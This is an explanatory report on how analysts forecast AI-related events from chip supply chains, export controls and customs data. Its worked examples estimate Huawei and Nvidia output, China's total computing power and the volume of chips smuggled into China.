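# Forecasting AI-related events by monitoring supply chains, national strategy and technology

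## What do analysts watch, and what are they trying to predict?

Analysts forecast AI-related events by monitoring supply chains, national strategy and technology for the physical and political conditions those events depend on. They then estimate which events are possible and how probable each one is. For example, a country might make enough chips to train leading AI models on its own, or a government might close or reopen the trade in those chips. Analysts outside governments and AI companies rarely see inside either, so they work from customs records, company accounts, satellite photographs of building sites, official gazettes and published research. Anything they track in these sources counts as an indicator if a change in it should alter the probability of an event that someone cares about.

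The work runs from observation to estimate to forecast to decision. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, offers an example of each step:

- Observation: in October 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found that critical parts of Huawei's flagship chip, the Ascend 910C, came from Taiwanese and South Korean manufacturers, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025).
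- Estimate: Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes open data on AI hardware, puts Huawei's output in 2025 at 800,000 Ascend chips.
- Forecast: in September 2026 the same institute's median projection for the whole of 2026 was 1.5 million.
- Decision: in December 2025 President Donald Trump let the American chip designer Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, having concluded that Huawei already offered comparable systems, according to Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025).

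The decision came months before that forecast and drew on a different one. Officials had estimates that Huawei's capacity to make the 910C would rise to "a few million" in 2026. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, objected that China might not be able to make the chip at scale. Epoch AI later allowed for only about 430,000 910Cs in 2026, all of them using stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. The first figure is for capacity and the second is for output, but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

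Analysts watch three fields: chips and the data centres that house them, government plans and decisions, and cryptography. Chips matter because they are the most important physical input to AI, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains, and because nearly the whole supply passes through one manufacturer. Governments decide who may buy the chips, chiefly through export controls, which require a licence to sell listed chips or chipmaking tools abroad, or forbid the sale. Cryptography matters because public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic curves, in which one key is public and the other secret, protect the connections over which AI companies move their models and the signatures that prove software genuine. A large enough quantum computer would break those methods. AI systems that are good at mathematics can also search for weaknesses in them, so progress in AI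 is an indicator in this field too.

Research institutes tend to publish their methods along with their numbers. The work collected under Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* ranges from customs data to individual data centres. Think tanks also forecast Chinese chip production for use in policy debates, as the Council on Foreign Relations does in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Investigative journalists find information that official records don't contain. Reporters from The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal spoke to sellers of banned chips, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) drew on such reporting to estimate how many chips smugglers had moved. Commercial analysts such as SemiAnalysis and TechInsights sell their research to investors and industry. Intelligence services also have intercepts and informants and keep formal lists of indicators, but they publish little.

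These groups use one another's estimates, so several published figures may rest on fewer independent measurements. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) says that its Huawei numbers combine other analysts' work. Those analysts' estimates for 2025 ranged from 200,000 Ascend chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (SemiAnalysis). The low figure may cover only chips made entirely within China, in which case the two estimates count different sets of chips.

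### Feasible and likely

Analysts need different evidence to judge whether an event can happen than to judge whether anyone will make it happen. Factory capacity, memory supply and electricity help them judge whether it is feasible. Its likelihood also depends on what people in governments and companies want.

An analyst who counted only chips and export licences would have forecast too many deliveries of Nvidia's H200 to China. The chip existed, and Washington had cleared it under a January 2026 rule that allowed case-by-case licences. That rule could permit exports of up to one million chips, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), an analysis from the American think tank IFP. But Beijing wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. In December 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was already complaining that China was turning the H200 down, according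 to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Several large Chinese internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, but some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, a Reuters figure cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November 2026 Nvidia told investors that it no longer shipped licensed chips of that generation to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

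The relation is a simple product:

P(event) = P(feasible) × P(someone does it, given that it is feasible)

If a forecaster puts 95% on Nvidia having both the chips and the licences, and 30% on Beijing then letting the chips in, the chance of delivery is 0.95 × 0.30, or about 29%. The feasibility estimate is therefore an upper limit on the chance of delivery, and it is most useful when it is low. For example, if there isn't enough memory for a million chips, Nvidia can't deliver that many this year, whatever Beijing decides.

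### How an AI chip is built

*How AI Chips Are Made* (Grunewald and Phenicie) divides chipmaking into design, fabrication and packaging. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design chips, which takes a year or longer, and send the layout to a fabrication plant. The plant starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, and etch the pattern into the material underneath. After hundreds of steps, another facility cuts the wafer into dies, single pieces of processed silicon.

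TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading-edge AI processor dies. It depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Huawei has lost legal access to TSMC and increasingly relies on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

To estimate chip output from a wafer count, analysts have to allow for defective dies, which are more common when dies are large. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, the share of good dies shrinks exponentially with die area. In Epoch AI's example, a process that yields 70% good dies at 137 mm² would yield about 12% at 800 mm² (0.7 raised to the power 800/137). A single die cannot be much larger than 850 mm², so designers now put several in one package.

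A processor also needs a supply of data fast enough that it doesn't sit idle. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it, and CXMT is the main Chinese producer. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory on an interposer, a base with thousands of fine wires. TSMC's version is called CoWoS. The four largest costs (processor dies, memory, packaging, and auxiliary parts such as boards) totaled roughly $53 billion in 2025 across the four chip designers whose costs Epoch AI tracks.

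Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two large processor dies with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Eight million stacks would cap output at one million Blackwells, however many processor dies TSMC made. Analysts therefore track each part separately, and the scarcest part can change. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's capacity would soon stop limiting Huawei. In Epoch AI's later model, memory is the limit in 2026, and by 2028 the weakness of each chip begins to matter more.

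### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count is misleading, so analysts convert counts to H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e value is its rated speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, uses the peak rate of arithmetic on 8-bit numbers as the rated speed, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100.

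Huawei's projected output of 1.5 million chips in 2026 can be converted to H100e by chip type. About 1.07 million belong to the newer Ascend 950 family, rated at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Each is worth 1,000 ÷ 1,979, or 0.505 H100e, for a total of 541,000. The other 430,000 are 910Cs, which do not natively support the 8-bit floating-point format, so the comparison uses 16-bit speeds instead. Each is worth 780 ÷ 989, or 0.789 H100e, for a total of 339,000. Together the chips are worth 880,000 H100e, which matches Epoch AI's published total. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output in the same year at 5.9 million chips, worth 23 million H100e. Huawei would therefore make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but with less than 4% of the computing power.

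The rating measures only theoretical arithmetic speed. The H100 and H200 have the same rating, so each counts as one H100e. But the H200 has 141 GB of memory compared with the H100's 80 GB, and moves data at 4.8 terabytes per second compared with 3.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The unit also leaves out networking, on which Huawei relies heavily. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72.

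Software can matter more than either. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens (fragments of words) per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. CFR reports that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, although its rated specifications imply 79%.

Counting only computing power leaves out memory and communication between chips, which changes the answer to some questions. An index published in November 2026 includes all three. The world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while 8-bit computing power alone had grown 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

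### US export controls, October 2022 to April 2025

Many forecasts about China depend on what could legally be sold there on a given date. The main steps below follow the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) unless an entry names another source.

- October 2022: the Commerce Department restricts sales to China of advanced chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of equipment for making such chips. Nvidia brings out the A800 and H800 for China, with the link between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second.
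- October 2023: the department adds limits on a chip's total processing performance and performance density, which catch the A800 and H800. In November Nvidia announces the H20, which has fewer processing cores but keeps fast memory.
- December 2024: new rules, which CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* dates to 2 December, extend the controls to HBM. They also cover more chipmaking and packaging tools, and the department puts 140 more entities on its restricted list.
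- January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule sorts the world's countries into three tiers for chip licences. The Trump administration rescinds it in May.
- April 2025: on the 9th the government tells Nvidia that the H20 now needs a licence for China. NVIDIA (2025) reports a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments.

### Basic forecasting terms

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable cases. In the list above, the US government restricted the chips that Nvidia was selling in China three times between 2022 and 2025, and each time Nvidia announced work on a replacement that the rules would allow. That rate of three out of three is a useful starting point for forecasting the next such case, though three cases are very few.

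A 90% interval is a range that the forecaster believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. In Epoch AI's sales data, the top of the range is typically about twice the bottom. Analysts often obtain such ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. They draw a random value for each uncertain input, compute the result, and repeat the process thousands of times. Estimates by You and colleagues put AMD's revenue from AI chips in the first quarter of 2025 at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, and the price of one model, the MI325X, at $10,000 to $20,000. If AMD had sold only that model, and every value within each range were equally probable, dividing revenue by price would give a median of 100,000 chips and a 90% interval of about 74,000 to 146,000. The lowest and highest possible results are 65,000 and 170,000, but random draws rarely put both inputs at their limits at once.

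Resolution means deciding, by criteria fixed in advance, whether a forecast event happened. The question "Will China receive 500,000 H200s by the end of 2026?" could resolve either way if nobody has specified whether chips waiting in Hong Kong count. The choice of source can also affect the result. Nvidia dates the H20 restriction to April 2025, while a Congressional Research Service table dates it to May.

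Once questions resolve, the Brier score measures how accurate the forecasts were. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives 90% to an event that happens and 70% to one that does not, the squared gaps are 0.01 and 0.49. They average 0.25, the same score the forecaster would have got by answering 50% to both questions.

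## How many AI chips exist, and who holds them?

No one publishes a count of the world's AI chips, so analysts estimate it from company revenue, the supply of parts or customs records. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates, mainly from revenue, that designers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025. The total was about 12 million in mid-2025 and grew 2.6-fold over the next twelve months, which would put it at roughly 31 million by the end of June 2026.

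### Counting from company accounts

Nvidia is the easiest designer to track, because every quarter it reports its revenue from "compute", a category made up almost entirely of AI chips and the servers around them. Epoch AI turns that revenue into computing power in four steps:

1. Take Nvidia's compute revenue and remove the small share, at most 5%, that comes from software and cloud services.
2. Divide the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors about its sales.
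3. Divide each model's revenue by its estimated price, which comes from press reports and analysts, to get a number of chips.
4. Multiply that number by the model's H100e value.

For example, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, its less powerful chip for China, in spring 2025. Epoch AI estimates that an H20 cost $10,000 to $13,000 that year, with a central estimate of $11,400. Dividing revenue by the central price gives about 404,000 chips, and the price range gives 354,000 to 460,000. Each H20 counts as about 0.15 H100e, so these chips equal roughly 60,000 H100e. Epoch AI assigns nearly all of them to Chinese owners.

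Nvidia has disclosed enough sales data to test the method. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) for $100 billion, and 3 million Blackwells, excluding sales in China. Epoch AI's breakdown puts Hopper revenue at about $126 billion. Dividing that by $30,000 a chip would give 4.2 million chips, and dividing it by $25,000, the average price implied by Huang's figures, would give 5 million.

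Epoch AI's full model gives 4.3 million Hoppers, close to Huang's number, but Epoch AI had raised its price assumptions partly to fit his disclosure. The Blackwell estimate of 2.54 million is a better test, and it was about 15% too low. Epoch AI may have set its Blackwell prices too high or assigned too much revenue to Hopper, but it has not determined which.

Google's chips require more guesswork. Google buys its tensor processing units (TPUs) through the chip company Broadcom, which had about $20 billion in AI chip revenue in 2025. You et al. estimate that 65% of this revenue came from custom processors and that Google accounted for about 90% of that share, or roughly $12 billion. Google doesn't publish what it pays per chip, so they estimate the manufacturing cost and add Broadcom's profit. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 ($1,000 ÷ 0.4). They estimate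 a price of $12,000 for the TPU v7, while one research firm estimated $8,000. At the lower price, the same revenue would mean 50% more chips.

For Amazon's Trainium2 chip, You and colleagues based their estimate on data centers rather than financial figures. They used satellite analysis and company statements to estimate that 1.3 million of the chips were at two campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, by January 2026. They judged that this was about half of all Trainium2s and put the total at 2.5 million. Epoch AI now relies mainly on a figure Amazon has disclosed.

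### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates how many AI chips each company owns by combining sellers' statements about their customers with analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. It found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of the world's total, equivalent to 5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

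The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI owns very few, but Epoch AI estimates that it was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, based on the 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power capacity that OpenAI had disclosed and the specifications of Nvidia's servers. The ownership data lists those chips under the cloud companies that rent them to OpenAI, such as Microsoft and Oracle. Google, by contrast, devotes about half of its machine-learning capacity to its cloud business. An analyst who used ownership to judge how large a model each company could train would therefore put Google too high and OpenAI far too low.

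Some of the chips that designers have sold are not yet running. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. If chips take one quarter to go into service, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025, and if they take two quarters, 12 million were. OpenAI's share of the operating total would be 11% in the first case and 14% in the second.

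These totals are stocks, which count every chip sold up to a given date, including those that have since worn out. A flow counts only what designers sell in one period. For example, Broadcom's shipments of about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100e according to Epoch AI, are a flow. The quarterly additions to the world's computing capacity are also a flow, and Epoch AI estimates that they have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

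Shares of the world's AI chip stock also depend on the unit of measurement. In mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 50% of the world's AI computing power but about 73% of its capacity to run AI agents, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of Epoch AI's data.

### Counting from components

An estimate of chip sales is too high if making that many chips would have required more processor wafers, packaging or memory than factories supplied. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents a database that compares the components needed for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon chips with the supply.

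Epoch AI estimates the supply of each part differently. TSMC reports its revenue from each generation of wafers, and its 3-nanometre wafers brought in $8.01 billion in the last quarter of 2025. At about $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. TSMC does not disclose its CoWoS packaging capacity, so Epoch AI draws a straight line between analysts' year-end figures of 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month for 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 for 2025. It measures HBM in dollars, starting from Micron's statement that the whole market was worth about $35 billion in 2025.

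Epoch AI estimates use by multiplying the number of chips from its sales data by what each chip contains. For example, Nvidia's B300, the later version of Blackwell, has 288 GB of HBM. If HBM costs $15 per GB and packaging failures ruin 5% of chips along with their memory, one million B300s would need about $4.5 billion of HBM (1,000,000 × 288 × $15 ÷ 0.95). That is 40% of the estimated world supply in the last quarter of 2025.

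Factories make a chip's parts weeks before the designer sells the chip, so Epoch AI assigns some of the parts to the quarter before the sale. It assumes a lag of eight weeks for packaging and memory and ten weeks for processor wafers. A quarter has 13 weeks, so for chips sold between April and June, it assigns 8/13 (about 62%) of the packaging and memory and 10/13 (about 77%) of the wafers to the previous quarter. Epoch AI also adds chips that designers had made but not sold, including some 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly held at the end of 2025.

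Epoch AI found that the four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor wafers. With the ten-week lag for wafers and other changes to the method, the shares are 87% for packaging, 90% for HBM and 10% for wafers.

These shares suggest that packaging and memory limited AI chip output more than wafers did. AI chip designers that wanted more wafers could try to outbid other buyers, who took almost nine-tenths of the supply. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four AI designers combined. Other buyers took little of the packaging and memory supply, so AI chip output could grow only as fast as suppliers added capacity.

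A high share doesn't prove a shortage, because CoWoS serves mainly AI chips and they would take up most of it even if TSMC had spare capacity. But suppliers were also turning business away. TSMC's chief executive repeatedly described CoWoS as sold out, and SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their HBM for the year.

The bottleneck also moved from packaging to memory during 2025. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, but only 83% to 86% for the rest of 2025, as TSMC added capacity. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% at the end of 2025, so by then a new memory factory was a better indicator of future chip output than a new packaging line.

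Analysts can also look for signs of Chinese stockpiling in the HBM supply left over after the four designers' purchases. In the last quarter of 2024, when American controls on HBM sales to China were about to take effect, this leftover was 36% of all HBM, worth about $2.65 billion. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone exported about 7 million stacks to Chinese companies that December. The leftover share fell to 15% in the next quarter. Analysts can't treat all of the leftover as Chinese stockpiling, because it also includes other designers' purchases, unused capacity and errors in the model.

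Component supply limits how much Epoch AI's sales estimates could understate the number of chips. If the four designers used 87% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, 15% more chips would have used all of it. The component figures aren't an independent count, though, because they are partly calculated from those sales estimates.

### Counting from customs records

Company accounts often show who bought chips but not where the chips went. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched an explorer that estimates where they went from customs records and domestic production. Epoch AI estimated that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

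The American share of new supply rose from 60% to 63% a year between 2022 and 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that summarises the data. China received 18% of the chips by number, but they were weaker on average.

Customs records don't list AI chips separately, because no product code covers only them. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses two common stand-ins: code 854231, for processors and controllers, and code 847180, for certain data-processing machines. The first also covers the processors in laptops and cars. Countries imported $304 billion of goods under that code in 2023, while Nvidia's compute revenue over almost the same period was $38.9 billion.

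American customs data uses finer, ten-digit codes, but researchers still have to decide which ones count as AI-related. In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, the economist Michael Waugh used a language model to identify the codes for goods used to build and run AI infrastructure. These goods, which include far more than chips, made up 23% of US imports in 2025.

Assembly in third countries distorts the figures further. Suppose TSMC makes a processor in Taiwan, a contractor in Mexico builds it into a server, and a data centre in Texas buys the server. Mexico records a processor arriving from Taiwan, and the United States records a computer arriving from Mexico. An analyst who adds up both countries' imports counts the chip twice, and one who looks only at American chip imports misses it.

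Trade balances can be just as misleading. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) points out that South Korea, one of the world's most important chipmakers, imports more semiconductors from the United States than it exports there. Trade statistics also record a shipment's value but not its computing power, so analysts who use them need estimates of prices and product mix.

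### How much computing power does China have?

China's total is especially uncertain because smugglers bring in some of its chips and its companies rent others abroad. Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese AI computing systems as a lower bound, because the data cover only systems that researchers have verified.

In April 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published two estimates by different authors, who did not compare numbers until both had finished. One of them, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, adds up four sources of supply:

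| Source of computing power | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The medians add up to about 2.8 million H100e, and the range for the total is 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

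The other estimate, by ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino, starts from the work the chips do. Corvino estimates that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses keep 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so this work requires 431,000 H100e. Training requires another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. Corvino then assumes that only 20% of the chips China has bought are in use at any given moment, which implies that China has bought about 2.8 million H100e (558,000 divided by 0.2).

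The match proves little, because Corvino considered anything from 10% to 30% plausible for that last assumption, and any value above about 12% would have put the total inside the supply estimate's range. The totals would run from 5.6 million at 10% down to 1.9 million at 30%.

The last step also appears to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for users or for the next training run. If 20% is the share of chips at work, only the number of chips at work should be divided by 20%. That number is 237,000 plus an average of about 34,000 for training (298 million chip-hours a year ÷ 8,760 hours), which gives a total of about 1.4 million chips, half the published figure.

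Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would be roughly a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. The smuggling estimate leaves out chips rented abroad. Without rented chips, ChinaTalk's supply estimate falls to 1.8 million, so the two sources roughly agree on how much computing power is inside China. But this agreement isn't independent evidence either, because ChinaTalk took its numbers for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips from Epoch AI.

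An official figure could provide a separate check. According to a reader's comment under ChinaTalk's supply article, a Chinese government speech put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025 (one petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100e.

Estimates for 2026 are further apart. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November, uses a new model in which rented chips make up about a fifth of China's computing power, down from over a third in April. It puts rented clusters at about 1.2 million H100e, which implies a total of around 6 million. China's computing power excluding rented chips would then have grown from 1.8 million to nearly 5 million H100e in seven months. New production can't explain most of that growth, since Epoch AI projects that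 Huawei will make only 880,000 H100e in the whole year. The new model must therefore use a different counting method.

Epoch AI's customs data suggests a lower total for China of about 3 million H100e, a tenth of the roughly 31 million sold worldwide by mid-2026. Rented chips explain only part of the gap between 3 million and 6 million, so a forecast that depends on China's total should allow for at least that range.

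## How do analysts estimate smuggling?

To estimate how many chips are smuggled into China, analysts rely on the cases that come to light and on the sellers whom reporters find. In April 2026, Epoch AI combined both kinds of evidence and produced a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI separately estimates the volume of diversion, when chips leave the legitimate supply chain, and resale, when they reach buyers in China. Every smuggled chip goes through both steps, so the two totals should roughly agree.

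### From alleged cases to a total

For the diversion side, Epoch AI collected a dozen cases from indictments and press investigations. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, worth 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of that computing power:

- Supermicro, an American server maker: US prosecutors accuse employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China. Epoch AI puts this at about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e.
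- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore: Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would be worth about 111,000 H100e. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

Some of these chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers there, though it also alleges that the front company sent on most of what it bought. Epoch AI therefore uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for Supermicro and zero to 50,000 chips for Megaspeed. It then discounts the total for inaccurate reports, keeping a median of 80%. Finally, it divides the result by the detection rate, the share of all diversion that has come to light,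 which it estimates at a median of about 25%.

A simplified version of the calculation takes the middle of each range:

1. Count three-quarters of the Supermicro chips (106,000 H100e), half of the Megaspeed chips (55,000) and all of the other ten cases (30,000), for a total of 191,000.
2. Multiply by 0.8 for inaccurate reports, which leaves 153,000.
3. Divide by 0.25 for undetected cases, which gives 612,000.

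Epoch AI's full simulation has a somewhat lower median of 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that width comes from the last step. With everything else held fixed, the total moves as follows:

| Assumed detection rate | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI drew on research into other offences, which suggests that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

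Epoch AI also gives two ranges for this rate. The main text gives 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, and a footnote gives 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The footnote's figures better fit a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve that Epoch AI uses elsewhere in the model. The median of a lognormal distribution is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends, which is 24.5% for the footnote's range and 28.3% for the main text's, so the simulation probably used the narrower range. The central estimate hardly changes either way, but a reader who takes 80% from the main text would think a low total more plausible than it is in the model.

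Dividing by the detection rate also magnifies every new allegation. At 80% accuracy and 25% detection, each additional H100e in the case table adds 3.2 H100e to the estimated total. That is reasonable if the new case means there is more smuggling than analysts had thought. If investigators have instead found a larger share of the same total, the detection rate should rise and the estimate should barely change. ChinaTalk faced this choice when the Supermicro allegations became public. It raised the lower bound in its own simulation, and its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

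### From vendors to a total

Selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal inside China, so vendors advertise and reporters can talk to them. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported finding more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the think tank CNAS, estimated smuggling in 2024 by multiplying the number of vendors by sales per vendor. They assumed the true number of vendors could be about half or double the reported number, and set a 90% interval of 38 to 150. For sales per vendor, they assumed 17 to 1,000 chips a month. Epoch AI uses the same two ranges for 2024.

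Both ranges are skewed, so the right midpoint is again the square root of the product of the two ends. That gives about 75 vendors selling about 1,560 chips each, or 117,000 chips in total. Grunewald and Fist's published median is higher, at about 140,000, probably because their model includes a second route, in which cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy chips in bulk and ship some to China. Grunewald and Fist gave a 20% chance that smugglers used both routes on a large scale in 2024, and assumed one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year.

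The weakest input is sales per vendor. The press reports that Grunewald and Fist collected imply an average of about 200 chips a year, which is the bottom of their range. If all 75 vendors sold that many, the total would be 15,000 chips, and at the top of the range it would be 900,000. They allowed for much higher sales because reporters had learned of single orders for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the largest operations may stay out of the press. They also acknowledge that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders, which would bias the average upward.

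As a separate check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual processor cards. Among sellers who mentioned their stock, those offering servers had about 1,200 chips on average, and those offering cards had about 400. If every listing had the average stock for its type, the total would be about 98,000 chips (57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400). That is similar to the annual estimate, but it measures stock on offer in December 2024, not a year's sales. Some listings are probably fake, and two sellers may advertise the same goods.

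Epoch AI extended the vendor model to 2025. Fewer reporters counted vendors that year, so it used a wider range of 20 to 200 vendors. For April to July, when the US government had blocked H20 sales to China, it raised the upper limit on a vendor's sales to the equivalent of 40,000 chips a year. The Financial Times had reported that one seller, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in that period.

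Epoch AI also assumed that vendors' sales partly rise and fall together, with all vendors sharing the same good or bad year but also differing individually. If every vendor sold the same number of chips in a simulation run, the range of totals would be too wide, but if each vendor's sales varied independently, high and low sellers would cancel out and make it too narrow.

The last adjustment accounts for chips that buyers bring in without a vendor or broker. Epoch AI assumes that vendors and brokers handle 82% of smuggled chips, with a 90% interval of 57% to 96%. Dividing the 117,000 chips from the midpoint calculation by 0.82 gives about 143,000 for 2024. For the full period through 2025, the resale-based estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

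### Why blending raises the median

Epoch AI's combined median is 660,000, which is above the equal average (615,000) of the two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, even though Epoch gives more weight to the lower estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined figure is higher because it is the median of many simulation runs, each of which draws one random value from each estimate and computes their weighted average.

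Averaging the two sides raises the median because both have a long tail of very high values, and averaging spreads the effect of that tail over more of the results. Suppose each side is equally likely to be 300,000, 500,000 or 1.3 million, so that each has a median of 500,000. Five of the nine equally likely pairs include at least one value of 1.3 million and average 800,000 or more, so the median of the nine averages is 800,000. Extreme results also become rarer, because both sides have to be extreme at once.

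A 60% weight on diversion comes close to reproducing Epoch AI's result. If both estimates are lognormal with the published medians and ranges, their weighted average has a median of about 660,000 and an interval of about 290,000 to 1.5 million. Picking one of the two at random in each run, with the same weights, would instead give a median of about 590,000 and an interval of roughly 190,000 to 1.9 million.

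The narrower interval that averaging produces is justified only if the errors on the two sides are independent, and here they are only partly independent. Five of the smaller cases appear in both sets of evidence. Supermicro servers also feature prominently in the Financial Times' reporting on resale, and Epoch AI can't tell how many of those servers are also covered by the indictment.

The choice of method matters most at the low end of the estimate. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000 H100e, but based on the diversion estimate alone, there would be about a one in five chance that it is below that figure.

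### How independent are the estimates?

Epoch AI compared its medians with the two main earlier estimates:

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | H100e, 2024 | H100e, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | about 140,000 | 103,000 | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | – | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 480,000 |

The three estimates broadly agree, but they are not independent because they share much of their evidence. Epoch AI took its vendor numbers for 2024 from Grunewald and Fist. ChinaTalk took Grunewald and Fist's whole estimate for 2024 and added its own for 2025 from a similar simulation. All three also draw on the same few newspaper investigations. If some of the 70 distributors were one business with several storefronts, all three estimates would be too high.

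ChinaTalk also counts each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as a full H100e in its total of 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI reads Grunewald and Fist's model as including about one-third A100s, an older and slower chip, so the table has 103,000 H100e instead. With that figure, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000. ChinaTalk's 90% interval is too wide because it was calculated by adding the two years' lower ends (17,500 + 176,000) and upper ends (780,000 + 565,000), and both years are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

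Most of the remaining disagreement is about which chips smugglers carried in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that they carried 280,000 chips that year and ChinaTalk estimates 216,000, a difference of 30%. The difference in computing power is 54%, because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips were Blackwells.

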